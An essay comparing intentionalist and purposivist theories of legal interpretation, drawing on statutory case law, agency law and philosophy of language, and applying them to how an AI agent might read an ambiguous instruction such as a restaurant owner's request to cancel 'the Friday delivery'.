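# Actual Intent or Attributed Purpose: What an AI Should Track When It Interprets Instructions

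## Two ways to read an instruction

Almost every instruction leaves something open, so whoever carries it out has to interpret it. Legal theorists disagree about what the interpreter should look for. Intentionalists think the interpreter should find out what the author actually meant. Purposivists, in the most influential version of their view, think the interpreter should serve the aim a reasonable author of the same words would have had. Theorists developed both positions mainly for statutes and constitutions, but the same choice now arises for AI agents, software systems that send messages, place orders and make payments on someone's behalf. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the instructions these agents receive are usually open to more than one reading, so an agent has to interpret them and use discretion, which can mean departing from what the person explicitly said.

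### The Friday delivery

A restaurant owner writes to her AI agent: "Cancel the Friday delivery." Two deliveries are due that day, food from a wholesaler and flowers from a florist. Friday is a public holiday, when many restaurants close, and food left at a locked kitchen spoils, so a reasonable owner who sent that message would mean the food. But this owner means the flowers, which she always calls "the delivery", and it has not occurred to her that anyone could read the message differently.

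An agent that tracks what she meant searches her earlier messages for signs of it, finds the habit and cancels the flowers. An agent that tracks what a reasonable owner would be aiming at cancels the food instead, so if she opens on Friday, she will have the flowers but nothing to cook.

"The Friday delivery" fits both orders equally well. Philosophers of language call a phrase like this an incomplete description. Someone who says that the table is covered with books does not mean that the world contains only one table, and the listener has to work out from context which table is meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on descriptions explains that it is difficult to find a principled basis for completing such a phrase one way rather than another. Here, "the Friday delivery of food" and "the Friday delivery of flowers" are both good completions. The entry also describes Saul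 Kripke's distinction between what a speaker's words refer to and what the speaker is using them to refer to. Someone who sees Johnson raking leaves in the distance, mistakes him for Jones and says that Jones is working hard has used Jones's name to talk about Johnson. The name still refers to Jones, but the owner's phrase does not by itself refer to either order, so the agent needs something besides the words to choose between them.

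### Actual intent and attributed purpose

The owner is the agent's principal, the person an agent, human or AI, acts for and takes instructions from. Her actual intent is what she meant or wanted when she gave the instruction. The instruction's attributed purpose is the aim a reasonable person would have had in giving it in that setting, whether or not the owner had that aim. Here the actual intent is to stop the flowers, and the attributed purpose is to stop the food.

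Actual intent is a fact about someone's mind, whereas attributed purpose is something an interpreter constructs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation*, the "objectified" intention that a reasonable person would attribute to a legislature is not a genuine intention, since a legislature can have one without any corresponding mental state. Intentionalism is the view that interpretation should recover the author's actual intent. It is closely related to "intent alignment" in AI research, the property of an AI that is trying to do what its principal wants. Purposivism is the view that interpretation should serve the purpose of the text. In its best-known statement, the legal scholars Henry Hart and Albert Sacks tell judges to assume that a legislature consists of reasonable people with reasonable purposes.

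People use "purposivism" less consistently than these definitions suggest. Smith (2019), in *What is Statutory Purpose?*, found no consensus among judges or scholars about what a statute's purpose is. Some mean the actual legislature's intentions, usually the broader ones, some mean the intentions a reasonable legislator would have had, and others mean the statute's role in the legal system as a whole. A purposivist who means the actual legislature's broader aims is a kind of intentionalist. Only the version based on attributed purpose can require the agent to cancel the food when it knows the owner meant the flowers, so the name "purposivism" is most useful when reserved for that version.

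The attributed purpose depends on how much of the actual owner's situation we include when we construct the reasonable owner. If the reasonable owner is someone who runs a restaurant and has two deliveries due on a holiday, she means the food. If she also shares this owner's habit of calling the flowers "the delivery", she means the flowers, and the two readings agree. The encyclopedia's entry on legal interpretation raises the same difficulty for purposivism in law. Different idealising assumptions yield different purposes, so a purposivist has to say which assumptions to make and why the result should count. Attributed purpose competes with actual intent only if the construction leaves out something about the actual person, because otherwise the two are the same.

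Neither approach is literal, and the dispute over literal reading is a separate one. In *Mannai Investment Co Ltd v Eagle Star Life Assurance Co Ltd*, as reported in the Estates Gazette, a London tenant had the right to end its lease on 13 January 1995 but mistakenly gave notice for 12 January. A majority of the House of Lords upheld the notice because a reasonable recipient who knew the lease would have seen that the tenant wanted to end it on the permitted day. Lord Goff, dissenting, compared the notice to a key that does not fit the lock. The tenant's actual intent and the reasonable reading pointed to the same day, so the case separates literal reading from both approaches but doesn't help us choose between intentionalism and purposivism. Much of the legal debate is also about how literally to read a text. Brannon's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023), a guide written for the United States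 Congress, names the two main theories as purposivism and textualism, the view that judges should keep mainly to the text. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) groups purposivism and intentionalism together, apart from textualism, as options for an AI that applies legal rules. A developer who rejected textualism would still have to choose between those two to decide what the agent does about the flowers.

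### The reasonable person as evidence and as standard

Both kinds of agent may ask what a reasonable owner would have meant. They differ in what they do with the answer.

Suppose that nineteen out of twenty owners who sent this message before a public holiday would mean the food. An agent that tracks actual intent and knows nothing else about this owner should guess the food. Then it reads her earlier messages and judges that she is a hundred times more likely to write "the delivery" when she means flowers than when she means food. This shifts the odds from 19 to 1 for the food to 100 to 19 for the flowers, a probability of about 84 per cent. Perhaps that is still too low to act on without checking with her, but what a reasonable owner would mean was only evidence of her intent, and better evidence has now outweighed it. The agent ends up with an inferred intent, which is a conclusion about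 what this person did mean and can be wrong.

An agent that uses the reasonable owner as its standard treats the nineteen out of twenty as partial evidence of what the instruction requires, not as odds about this owner. Evidence about her private habits matters only if it changes what a reasonable person in that setting would have been aiming at. The agent assigns an aim to her without finding that she had it, so the aim is an imputed intent. The agent can be wrong about what a reasonable owner would want, but learning that she meant the flowers does not show that it was wrong.

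The philosophy of art has a pure example of the second use. Hypothetical intentionalists hold that a work's meaning is the best hypothesis a suitably informed audience could form about the artist's intention from public evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* explains that, on this view, knowledge of the real intention never overrides the hypothesis. Noël Carroll objected that it is odd to keep the hypothesis if the artist's diary shows it was false and the real intention fits the work well. Jerrold Levinson replied that the hypothesis was only meant to settle what the work means, not what the artist meant. That seems a fair answer for a novel, whose readers may care more about the book than about its author. It is a much weaker answer for a cancelled delivery, because the owner who wrote to her agent wasn't trying to produce a sentence with a meaning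 of its own.

Smith raises a similar doubt about statutes. If the actual legislators were reasonable, asking what a reasonable legislator would have intended is a sensible way to learn what they intended. But Smith sees no obvious reason why a hypothetical legislator's intentions should help make the law what it is, since any authority a statute gets from its makers comes from the actual ones. Smith even suggests that Hart and Sacks may have been advising judges on how to identify a purpose, not offering a theory of what a purpose is. If so, in the founding text of purposivism, they used the reasonable person only as evidence of purpose. The argument applies fairly directly to the restaurant, where the agent may cancel orders only because the owner, not a hypothetical reasonable person, has authorised it to.

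Everyday conversation also favours the evidential use. According to the encyclopedia's entry on legal interpretation, someone reading a note from a spouse succeeds only to the extent that they recover what the spouse intended to communicate, not what a reasonable person would have taken the note to mean. The entry borrows an example from Antonin Scalia, the American judge best known for textualism. A person who asks "Do you use a cane?" wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether you have your grandfather's cane hanging in the hall. The ordinary reading is right because it picks out what such a speaker most likely wants to know. Some philosophers have made the same argument about art and faced the objection that a work of art is more like a monologue than a conversation. That objection does not apply to an owner who sends her agent a message, because she is in a conversation and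 can answer questions.

The reasonable person can also serve as a listener. In *The Metasemantics of Contextual Sensitivity*, King asks what makes a word like "she" or "that" refer to a particular thing on a particular occasion. King answers that the speaker must intend that thing, and that a competent, attentive and reasonable hearer who knows what the participants in the conversation take for granted would know that the speaker intends it. In one of King's examples, a spectator at a crowded ocean festival has one distant competitor in mind, waves vaguely towards thousands of people and says that "she" looks like a strong swimmer. The spectator's intention is definite, but the listener has no way of knowing it, so King concludes that the word refers to no one.

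King offers the account for pronouns and similar words and thinks it probably covers many other expressions that depend on context. Extending it to "the Friday delivery" gives a result that neither agent reached. If the owner and the agent have exchanged messages for a year, a reasonable listener in the agent's place would know that she means the flowers, so the phrase refers to them. If this is her first day with the agent, the phrase refers to neither order. It can't refer to the food, because she never intended the food and King's listener can only detect an intention she has. An agent that reasoned this way on the first day would write back and ask which delivery she meant.

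The difference between evidence and standard remains even if the agent asks her what she meant. If she replies "the flowers", both agents will cancel the flowers. The agent that tracks actual intent treats the reply as evidence of what the first message required all along, while the agent that tracks attributed purpose treats it as a new, clearer instruction that replaces the first. The difference matters in practice when the agent cannot reach her before the wholesaler's deadline, and later when she and the agent's developer have to decide whether it made a mistake.

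### When she is mistaken about Friday

In another version of the case, the owner does mean the food, but only because she wrongly believes the restaurant is closed on Friday. The agent can read the booking calendar, which shows that the restaurant is fully booked that evening.

This is confused intent, which is intent that rests on a false belief, as here, contradicts itself, or is missing on the point at issue. The agent may know exactly what she meant, so better inference will not help. She wants the agent to cancel the food, but she also wants a kitchen that can serve whoever has booked, and these two wants conflict. The encyclopedia's entry on legal interpretation describes a legislature in the same position. It intends to quarantine everyone with a contagious disease, and it also intends the quarantine to cover psoriasis, which it wrongly believes to be contagious. Both intentions are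 real and they conflict, so an intentionalist who says only "follow the intention" has not said what to do about either the psoriasis patient or the food.

Purposivism does not obviously do better, because its answer depends on what the reasonable owner believes about Friday. If she shares the real owner's false belief, she cancels the food. If she has the booking calendar, she has no reason to cancel the food, so if she sends the message anyway, she presumably means the flowers. An agent that followed this second version would cancel the flowers, which the real owner neither meant nor wants to lose. One could say instead that no reasonable owner with the calendar would send such a message. Smith finds the same gap in the theory of statutes. There are some statutes that no reasonable legislator would have enacted, and it is unclear how to ask what a reasonable legislator would have intended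 by one. Yet it is implausible that such a statute has no purpose at all, as opposed to a bad one.

Another candidate is her idealised intent, which is what she would want if she were better informed and more reflective. She would then presumably want the agent to leave the food order alone, whereas her actual intent is to have it cancelled. Idealised intent also differs from attributed purpose, because it starts from her own aims and corrects her beliefs, while attributed purpose starts from the aims of a reasonable stranger. If she had her own reasons for wanting the restaurant empty on a holiday, an agent following her idealised intent would respect that, but one following attributed purpose might not.

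### What remains to be settled

What should an agent track when actual intent and attributed purpose differ, as they do with the flowers? What should it do when the principal's intent is confused, as it is with the food? And how well can it know either the intent or the purpose?

The last of these affects the other two, since a target is a poor one if the agent can rarely identify it. Attributed purpose can seem easier to know than actual intent, because interpreters who have never met the owner can compare their answers. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of agreement in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, using 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They tested how consistently a panel of interpreters judged whether responses complied with written rules. Rewriting ambiguous rules and telling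 the interpreters how to interpret them each made the judgments significantly more consistent. Such agreement is some evidence of what a reasonable reader would take a rule to require. It is much weaker evidence of what a particular author meant, because interpreters who all lack the same fact about her, such as what she calls her flowers, will tend to agree on the same wrong answer.

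## Arguments from the interpretation of statutes

The most developed arguments for attributed purpose come from statutory interpretation, because a judge cannot ask the legislature that passed a statute forty years ago what it meant, and the hundreds of people who voted for the statute may have had different aims. Some of these arguments may not apply to an agent with one living principal, such as a restaurant owner who can tell the agent what she meant.

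### Hart and Sacks's method

Hart and Sacks set out their version of purposivism in teaching materials for Harvard Law School, which reached their final form in 1958 but were not published in either man's lifetime. *Utopian Rationalism in American Legal Thought* (Kennedy 2022) describes the materials as a major influence on American lawyers until the early 1970s. Kennedy reads them as an answer to the apparent anomaly of unelected judges with long terms making law in a democracy.

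Ballotpedia's *Purposive theory* quotes the method's two steps. First, the court decides what purpose it ought to attribute to the statute and to the provision in dispute. Then it interprets the words to carry out that purpose as well as it can. It may not give the words a meaning they will not bear, or one that breaches a "policy of clear statement", a rule that courts will accept certain drastic readings only if the text is explicit. The word "ought" implies that the court assigns a purpose to the statute and does not have to find one in the legislators' minds.

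The court works out the purpose by comparing the law before the statute with the law after it and asking why reasonable legislators would have made the change. Hart and Sacks believed they were following *Heydon's Case*, an English decision of 1584 in which the judges looked for the "mischief" in the old law that Parliament wanted to cure. The court presumes that the legislators were "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably", unless the contrary "unmistakably appears".

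*The Significance of Purpose in Purposive Construction of Legislation* (Sales 2025), a lecture by a judge of the UK Supreme Court, discusses the British case *Cream Holdings v Banerjee*. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a court may not stop a publication before trial unless the applicant is "likely" to win at trial. "Likely" can mean anything from "more likely than not" to "may well". Under the old law, the applicant had to show only a serious question to be tried, so a newspaper might have to stay silent until the trial whenever someone had an arguable privacy claim. Lord Nicholls compared the Act with the old law, inferred that Parliament wanted to protect free speech better at this early stage, and concluded that "likely" had to mean something more demanding than the old test.

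An intentionalist could have reached the same result, since people had raised this worry while the bill was going through Parliament. But the intentionalist would treat the comparison of old and new law as evidence of what members actually meant, alongside debates, committee reports and earlier drafts. Hart and Sacks denied that a statute means whatever the legislature specifically intended on the disputed point.

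They were not entirely consistent about this. Green's *The Misunderstood History of Interpretation in England* points out that a few pages later they recommended that judges consult messages from the chief executive, commission reports and the statute's internal legislative history, all of which are evidence of what actual people wanted. Green also finds "reasonable legislature" ambiguous. If it means only a legislature that uses language sensibly, the method stays close to the enacted words. If it means a legislature with sensible policies, judges will tend to give statutes the meaning they think the statutes should have. *Interpreting Regulations* reports a related complaint that the presumption is politically naive. Robert Post, one of the critics, takes persistent, fierce political dispute as a sign that such reasonable persons do not run politics.

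### What counts as the purpose

Hart and Sacks's method requires a purpose, but Smith finds a serious problem with each of the three main accounts of what a statute's purpose is.

The most natural account of a statute's purpose, that it is what the legislators intended, conflicts with how lawyers usually use the term. In ordinary speech, "purpose" and "intention" are often interchangeable. If I walk quickly to the station to catch the next train, catching it is both my purpose and my intention. Lawyers, however, usually treat statutory purpose and legislative intent as separate things. They use the purpose as evidence of the intent or weigh it alongside the intent, and they could do neither if the two were the same.

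The usual reply is that a purpose is a more general intention. The difficulty with this reply appears in the ladder of intentions, the series of aims behind one act, in which each aim serves a more general one. Smith takes an example from Jeffrey Goldsworthy, an Australian legal theorist and leading intentionalist. The makers of a constitution adopt certain words to fix judges' salaries. They fix the salaries to make judges independent, they want judges to be independent so that decisions will be impartial, and they want impartial decisions for the sake of justice and the rule of law, which promote human dignity.

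What the provision requires can depend on which of these aims is its purpose. Suppose that high inflation makes the fixed salaries almost worthless, so that judges start to depend on favours. The government may not raise the salaries if the purpose is to fix them, but it probably should if the purpose is to keep judges independent. The constitution-makers had both aims, and the ladder doesn't show which one is the purpose. Almost every end on the ladder is also a means to the next one, so defining the purpose as the end and the intent as the means doesn't settle the question. Max Radin, who used the ladder metaphor in 1930, concluded that judges can choose how generally to describe a statute's purpose.

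The owner's message also serves several purposes, each more general than the last. She cancels the flowers to avoid a bill, avoids the bill to save money, and saves money to keep the restaurant going. An agent that knew all this and acted on the aim of saving money could cancel much more than the flowers. Knowing someone's actual intent therefore does not settle how general a purpose an agent may act on.

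The second account in Smith's survey defines purpose by what a reasonable legislator would intend. This keeps purpose distinct from actual intent, but it gives legal weight to the intentions of someone who never had the authority to make law. It does not settle which aim should guide interpretation either, because a reasonable legislator would also have several aims, which might conflict in circumstances nobody foresaw, and reasonable legislators disagree about controversial policies.

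On the remaining account, a statute's purpose is its function in the legal system as a whole. A statute can have a function its makers never thought of, as a tool can, because it operates alongside many laws they did not write. Smith objects that a statute's function in the legal system seems to be the same as its legal effect, which is what the judge was supposed to use the purpose to work out.

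Smith's own proposal returns to actual intentions but separates what the legislature meant to communicate from the state of affairs it wanted to bring about. *Saadeh v Farouki*, a 1997 American case, shows how these can conflict. Congress wanted fewer disputes between citizens of different states, or between citizens and foreigners, to reach the federal courts. It therefore treated foreigners with permanent residence as citizens of the state where they live. This kept out disputes between permanent residents and citizens of the same state. But it also let in some disputes between permanent residents and other foreigners, which Congress had apparently not considered. In those cases, the rule Congress meant to communicate had the opposite of the effect it wanted.

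On this proposal, a statute can have several purposes, and Smith excludes only those that could not properly help a judge. Promoting the common good is too broad an aim to settle disputes, and helping one company is too narrow to be a proper basis for a general law. Hidden aims such as winning the next election are also excluded, because a court that relied on them would be helping the government campaign. The remaining aims may still conflict, so a judge may still have to choose between them.

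### Four reasons for an objective intention

Even if actual intent is an intelligible target, many lawyers have replaced it with an objective one, partly because a legislature has many members and no shared mind. *Legislative Intentions in Antonin Scalia's and Bryan Garner's Textualism* (Goldsworthy, 2021) quotes a passage in which Scalia and Garner call the collective psychology of a legislature "a hopeless stew of intentions" and insist that its members agree only on the text. *The Statutory Interpretation Muddle* (Fallon, 2019) traces the lasting disagreement over method to the premise, shared by nearly all the theories, that we can find a statute's meaning in roughly the way we find the meaning of other utterances.

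Goldsworthy replies that Scalia and Garner need the intentions they reject. For example, they let judges correct obvious drafting errors, but a judge can call something an error only by supposing that the legislature meant something else. Goldsworthy and Richard Ekins had observed in 2014 that judges who deny the reality of legislative intentions "rarely practise what they preach". Smith adds that the same scepticism would apply to companies, associations and even courts. In 2009 the High Court of Australia accepted that a church could have intentions but doubted that a legislature could, and explained the difference only by saying that the context was different.

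These replies work well against someone who wants to interpret statutes without appealing to intention at all, but less well against a purposivist, who can correct drafting errors by asking what a reasonable legislature would have meant. Ekins's more ambitious reply is that a legislature's intention need not be a sum of its members' intentions. Smith notes that, on such a theory, the legislature might even have an aim that none of its members shares. That would answer the sceptic, but it would also make the legislature's intention much less like a state of mind and so closer to attributed purpose.

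Another reason for objectifying intent is that judges cannot see into legislators' minds. According to MacCallum's *Legislative Intent*, Radin argued in 1930 that genuine legislative intent is rare and that the records of legislative proceedings would not reveal it anyway. James Landis replied that "intent" can mean either intended meaning or purpose, and that intent in the first sense, at least, is common. The distinction matters because a judge can often tell what rule legislators meant to enact without knowing why each voted for it.

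The records can also mislead. Nelson (2005), in *What Is Textualism?*, reports Scalia's worry that legislators and their staff will fill the record with misleading statements to help their own causes. But this is an objection to one kind of evidence, and it assumes that there is an actual intent for the evidence to be wrong about. Attributed purpose is not always easier to establish, either. Sales quotes the American scholar William Eskridge, who thinks purpose can be "too easy to determine", leaving a judge with a great many conflicting purposes.

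The argument from fair notice is stronger. Statutes bind people who had no part in writing them and who need to know what they require. Scalia compared enforcing what a lawgiver meant, rather than what the lawgiver published, to the emperor Nero's supposed trick of posting edicts so high on pillars that people could not easily read them. Nelson imagines that Congress passes a statute regulating the fees of "lawyers". On the same day, its members and the President write secret statements that by "lawyers" they meant doctors, and seal them in envelopes that the courts may open if anyone sues. Nelson knows of no judge who would apply the statute to doctors, even if the statements were undoubtedly true.

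Intentionalists can accept this and say that the judge is still looking for what the legislature meant, but that fairness limits the evidence to what the public can see. British courts already apply such a limit, reading the explanatory notes that accompany a bill through Parliament but not the private notes that civil servants write for ministers. Some worries about notice have also faded. In 1951 Justice Robert Jackson objected that most American lawyers had no access to the debates in Congress, but anyone can now read recent debates and committee reports online.

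Still, on this reply, a judge who leaves the envelopes sealed knowingly enforces something other than what Congress meant, for the sake of the people bound by the statute. If only the author and the interpreter relied on the words, this reason for leaving them sealed would largely disappear.

The fourth reason concerns how to keep judges from finding whatever purpose or intention they prefer. Scalia thought "manipulability" was the most destructive feature of purposive interpretation, and made a similar complaint about searches of the legislative record. Sales answers that British courts use an objective method with a fixed order of priority. They start with the words of the provision, read them in the context of the whole statute, and give outside material, such as official reports and explanatory notes, a secondary role.

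Intentionalists reply that actual intent also limits judges and has a better claim to respect. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that it makes no sense to give anyone the power to make law unless we assume that the law they make is the law they intended to make. A judge who asks only what a reasonable legislature would have wanted may be following a decision that nobody made. Raz required only that lawmakers intend their text to have the meaning people would normally give such a text, so his view does not permit judges to search for private meanings.

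Andrei Marmor, another legal philosopher, tied the argument to our reason for accepting an authority. If I follow my doctor's advice because she knows more about medicine than I do, and her prescription is ambiguous, I should try to find out what she meant. But we accept some authorities mainly because everyone needs to follow the same rule, such as driving on the same side of the road. Then a reading everyone can settle on matters more than what the author meant.

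In *The Death of the Legal Author*, Rabanos and Spaić (2026) question whether law needs an intention behind it. In November 2023, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written an entire act adopted by the 35-member council, working from a 49-word prompt. The councillor had kept this quiet, expecting that the proposal would not otherwise come to a vote. Rabanos and Spaić think that a chatbot can produce legal text without intending anything, and they take this to support the view that law can exist without an intention. An intentionalist can reply that ChatGPT only drafted the act, while the councillors enacted it and presumably meant something by their votes.

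### Hidden bargains

The hardest cases for attributed purpose are those where the legislators' actual bargain differs from the purpose they defend in public. Suppose a clean-air statute requires filters only in power stations built after a certain date. Its sponsors explain that filters are cheaper to install in new stations. In fact, members from mining districts could have blocked the bill and agreed to support it only if it exempted existing stations. Years later, a company rebuilds most of an old station, and a court must decide whether the station counts as new.

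A reasonable legislator with the sponsors' stated aim would probably say yes, since filters are cheap to install during a rebuild. But the members who made the deal meant to protect old stations, even if their owners modernise them, and the statute would not exist without their votes. The deal also differs from the hidden motives Smith excludes, such as wanting to win an election, because it concerns which power stations the statute covers.

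Manning (2006), in *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?*, argues that purposivism fails to protect legislative compromises. Legislators can set reliable limits to a compromise only through detailed wording. If judges may adjust a statute's rules to fit its overall purpose, they will tend to smooth out awkward exceptions that some legislators may have demanded in return for their votes. Selby, in *Must Courts Respect Hidden Legislative Bargains?*, quotes an earlier version of this argument by Frank Easterbrook, a textualist judge: "What Congress wanted was the compromise, not the objectives of the contending interests."

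Easterbrook's version is an intentionalist argument, because it faults purposivism for defeating what the legislators wanted. Later textualists have made the argument more formal. They say a court can never know whether an odd phrase was part of a bargain, or whether the statute would have passed without it, so the court should enforce any clear phrase as if it might have been essential.

Selby tests this against the litigation over the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law. The Act offered tax credits to people who bought insurance on an exchange "established by the State", but some states had left it to the federal government to set up their exchanges. In 2014 a federal appeals court read the phrase literally and denied credits to people using the federal exchanges, partly because legislation often contains "compromises that courts must respect". But there was no direct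 evidence of a compromise on this point. *New York Times* interviews with more than two dozen people from both parties who had worked on the law suggested that the wording was a drafting error. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), six justices of the Supreme Court allowed the credits, relying on the Act's structure, its context and one of its central purposes. The other three thought the wording too clear to allow anything but the literal reading.

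On this evidence, enforcing the supposed bargain would have defeated both the Act's public purpose and what its authors actually meant. Selby accepts that the American Constitution gives political minorities power to insist on compromises, but finds no good argument that courts must therefore protect every compromise that might exist. A court that presumes a bargain without evidence is imputing an intent, just as it does when it attributes a reasonable legislator's purpose to a statute.

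Sales agrees with Manning that courts should respect compromises, but thinks that a quick reading of the text can misrepresent them. Sales thinks courts can best give a compromise practical effect by reasonably assessing the purpose, using public materials. This seems right when those materials record the compromise. In the power stations example, they record only the sponsors' respectable explanation, so a judge who relied on them would undo the deal. An intentionalist who learned about the deal from a private diary would avoid that mistake, but would enforce something the public could not have known about. The mining members' best protection was to put the date of construction into the text, though even that doesn't settle how the statute applies to the rebuilt station.

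### How far apart the two sides are

Nelson thinks the dispute between "subjective" intent and "objective" meaning is smaller than its participants suggest. Both sides, according to Nelson, are trying to find the rule that an "appropriately informed" interpreter would conclude the legislature meant to establish. Intentionalists do not look for purely subjective intent, since nearly all federal courts refuse to hear members of Congress testify about what they meant, even when the testimony might be accurate. Textualists also consider intent when they interpret a statute. They generally avoid readings that would make another part of it pointless, because legislators presumably wanted that part to do something.

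The two schools also mostly agree about how to treat the consequences that Congress hoped for. If Congress cuts the tax on capital gains in the hope of raising more revenue, and revenue falls, no judge of either school will change the rate. Nelson argues that the schools differ mainly in their attitude to rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, whereas a duty to drive reasonably is a standard. Textualists prefer rule-like methods of interpretation, such as a strong presumption that Congress used words in their usual sense. Someone who cared only about actual intent could also adopt that presumption if they thought judges were bad at telling reliable records from unreliable ones. In a reply to Manning, Nelson (2005) also accepted that textualists have a distinctive picture of the legislative process, which makes them slower to believe that a statute reflects shared policy goals beyond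 its own terms.

This argument brings textualists and intentionalists together, but it leaves out purposivists who use the reasonable legislator as a standard, not as evidence. Still, the practical gap between these purposivists and the others has narrowed. Liu observes that modern purposivists no longer claim that purpose can override unambiguous text. Manning now holds that textualists and purposivists disagree about which context to put first. Textualists prioritize evidence of how reasonable people use words, while purposivists prioritize evidence of how reasonable people solve problems.

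### The English courts choose objective purpose

English judges have gone further than American ones in separating a statute's purpose from what its authors intended. Green thinks American lawyers usually tell a simple and mostly wrong story about how this tradition developed. In that story, English judges looked for Parliament's purpose from *Heydon's Case* until 1769, when they banned evidence from parliamentary proceedings, and they returned to purpose in *Pepper v Hart* in 1992.

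Early modern judges had no evidence of how members of Parliament understood their statutes. When these judges spoke of Parliament's "intent", they were justifying the reading they thought morally best, on the assumption that Parliament was wise and just. Records that might reveal actual intentions became available only in the nineteenth century, and the courts disagreed for decades about whether to use them. By the early twentieth century, the country's highest judges had settled on following the plain meaning of the text and claimed, implausibly in Green's view, that their approach dated from 1769.

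They hoped this would discipline judges, but it could produce strange results. Sales describes a 1967 case about a workman who fell while mending a neon installation on a cinema. Safety regulations protected people repairing or maintaining a building. The House of Lords held that the regulations did not protect him, because he was repairing something on the building and not the building itself.

*Pepper v Hart* then allowed judges to consult evidence of Parliament's intent if a statute was ambiguous and the evidence was clear, and one judge spoke of giving effect to the legislature's "true intentions". Green shows that later courts instead ask what a hypothetical reasonable legislature would have been aiming at, and generally ignore what actual members intended. In *Spath Holme*, Lord Nicholls described the "intention of Parliament" as shorthand for the intention that the court "reasonably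 imputes to Parliament". A more recent judgment, quoted in Hodder Education Magazines' *Law updates*, refers to the meaning that "a reasonable legislature as a body" would be trying to convey.

Writers disagree about whether courts should still speak of legislative intention if it is imputed. Lord Burrows, a law professor who later joined the UK Supreme Court, called it "an unhelpful fiction" and wanted judges to stop mentioning it. *Lord Burrows on Legislative Intention, Statutory Purpose, and the 'Always Speaking' Principle* argues that his view is inconsistent and could undermine sound interpretation. Sales keeps the word and treats Parliament as an artificial person whose purposes citizens can reasonably infer. In an earlier lecture, Sales (2024) contrasted such legislatures with a single lawgiver such as a king, who acts for simple human purposes and whose words we understand as we would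 any individual's. The English courts' reasons for preferring an objective purpose therefore depend partly on the kind of author that made the law.

### Barak's weighting

In *Purposive Interpretation in Law*, Aharon Barak, a former president of the Supreme Court of Israel, holds that a legal text has both a subjective purpose, which is what its author actually wanted to achieve, and an objective purpose. Smith notes that the objective purpose combines elements of the reasonable-legislator approach with the fundamental values of the legal system. Barak argues that interpreters should work out both purposes and, if they conflict, weight them according to the type of text.

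The author's actual intention carries the most weight in interpreting wills, while objective purpose carries the most weight in interpreting constitutions. Contracts are closer to wills, because the parties' shared intention comes first. Statutes lie in between. Actual intention counts for more when a statute is recent, narrow in subject and precise in its rules. Objective purpose counts for more when a statute is old or broad, when it relies on open standards such as reasonableness, or when society's basic assumptions have changed since it was enacted.

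The clean-air statute has a narrow subject and a precise date, so under this scheme the legislators' real aim would count for a good deal at first and for less as the statute aged. The weights are not exact, and Barak leaves judges some discretion when the two purposes remain in conflict, the freedom that worried Scalia. But it is clear enough which features Barak counts in favour of actual intent, and a message that one person sent to her own agent this morning about a single order has nearly all of them.

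## Legal rules for agents, wills and shared homes

On Barak's weighting, actual intent counts heavily when one living person messages her own agent about a single order. Such messages fall under agency law, the rules for people who act for someone else and under that person's control. Agency law is the closest legal parallel to instructing an AI, and it has a rule for cases in which the principal means one thing and a reasonable reader would understand another.

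### Known meaning comes first

The rule is in section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which defines an agent's "actual authority", meaning what the principal has empowered the agent to do. The Restatement is a summary of American case law, issued in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Courts do not have to follow it, but they often do. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a free law-school text, reprints the section.

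Subsection (1) lets the agent do whatever the principal's words or conduct direct or imply, along with anything necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. Both depend on what the agent reasonably understands when deciding how to act. Subsection (2) explains when the agent's reading of the principal's words is reasonable. If the agent knows the meaning the principal gives the words, that meaning governs. How a reasonable person in the agent's position would read them matters only "in the absence of any meaning known to the agent." That person would take into account the context, the agent's duty of loyalty and any circumstances of which the agent has notice.

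The two standards therefore apply in sequence, so nobody has to weigh one against the other. The reasonable reading applies only when the agent doesn't know what the person actually meant. An agent who knows that the restaurant owner calls her flowers "the delivery" must cancel the flowers, even if most owners would have meant the food.

Even the fallback is closer to actual intent than it looks. Section 2.02 uses the standard of a reasonable reader who has the agent's information and is trying to understand this particular principal, rather than the reasonable author used for attributed purpose. Under a comment on the section, which *Governing AI Agents* quotes, agents are to "infer, in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done". Suppose the agent has found old messages that make it 84 per cent likely that the owner means the flowers. The agent may still not know what she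 means, but a reasonable person who had read the same messages would also think she probably meant the flowers, so the evidence still counts.

The law does depart from actual intent when an agent makes a reasonable mistake. If a new agent has never seen the owner's habit and has no chance to ask, it may well act within its authority when it cancels the food, even though the owner meant something else. But this rule sets how careful the agent has to be, and the agent should still be trying to find out what the owner meant. Similarly, a doctor who reasonably misdiagnoses a patient may not be at fault, but she was still trying to find out what was wrong.

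Subsection (3) limits how far an agent may go beyond the principal's instructions to serve the principal's broader aims. The agent's understanding of those aims has to fit what the principal has said or done, and what a reasonable person in the agent's position would infer from the circumstances of the appointment. Open Casebook gives the example of someone told to drive a package across the country, who may buy petrol on the principal's behalf but not a games console.

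In a less obvious example, a photographer authorises a business manager to endorse and deposit cheques from publishers, and the manager understands that this doesn't include making other agreements. A magazine then sends a cheque with a printed notice on the back that anyone who endorses it releases all claims against the magazine. Under section 2.02 the manager has no actual authority to give up the photographer's claims, even though the photographer wants the money and expressly allowed the manager to endorse cheques. This is because the manager doesn't believe that the permission goes that far and nothing in it suggests that it does.

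### "Buy no more horses"

Suppose the owner of a menagerie tells an agent, "Buy no more horses." The agent may still have to work out what this instruction requires, even though it is plain.

If the owner calls zebras "horses" and the agent knows this, the ban on buying horses covers zebras too. An agent who has never heard the owner use the word this way may buy a zebra, because a reasonable person in the same position would not expect the ban to include one.

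Circumstances may also change. Suppose the owner gave the instruction because the stables were full, but has since sold half the horses, and a fine mare comes up for sale while the owner is travelling. According to another comment on section 2.02, the agent must still decide what to do at the time of acting, even when the principal's language leaves no real doubt. So the agent should consider whether the owner would still object, and ask if possible. If the owner can't be reached, the case for buying the mare depends on how sure the agent is that lack of space was the only reason for the ban.

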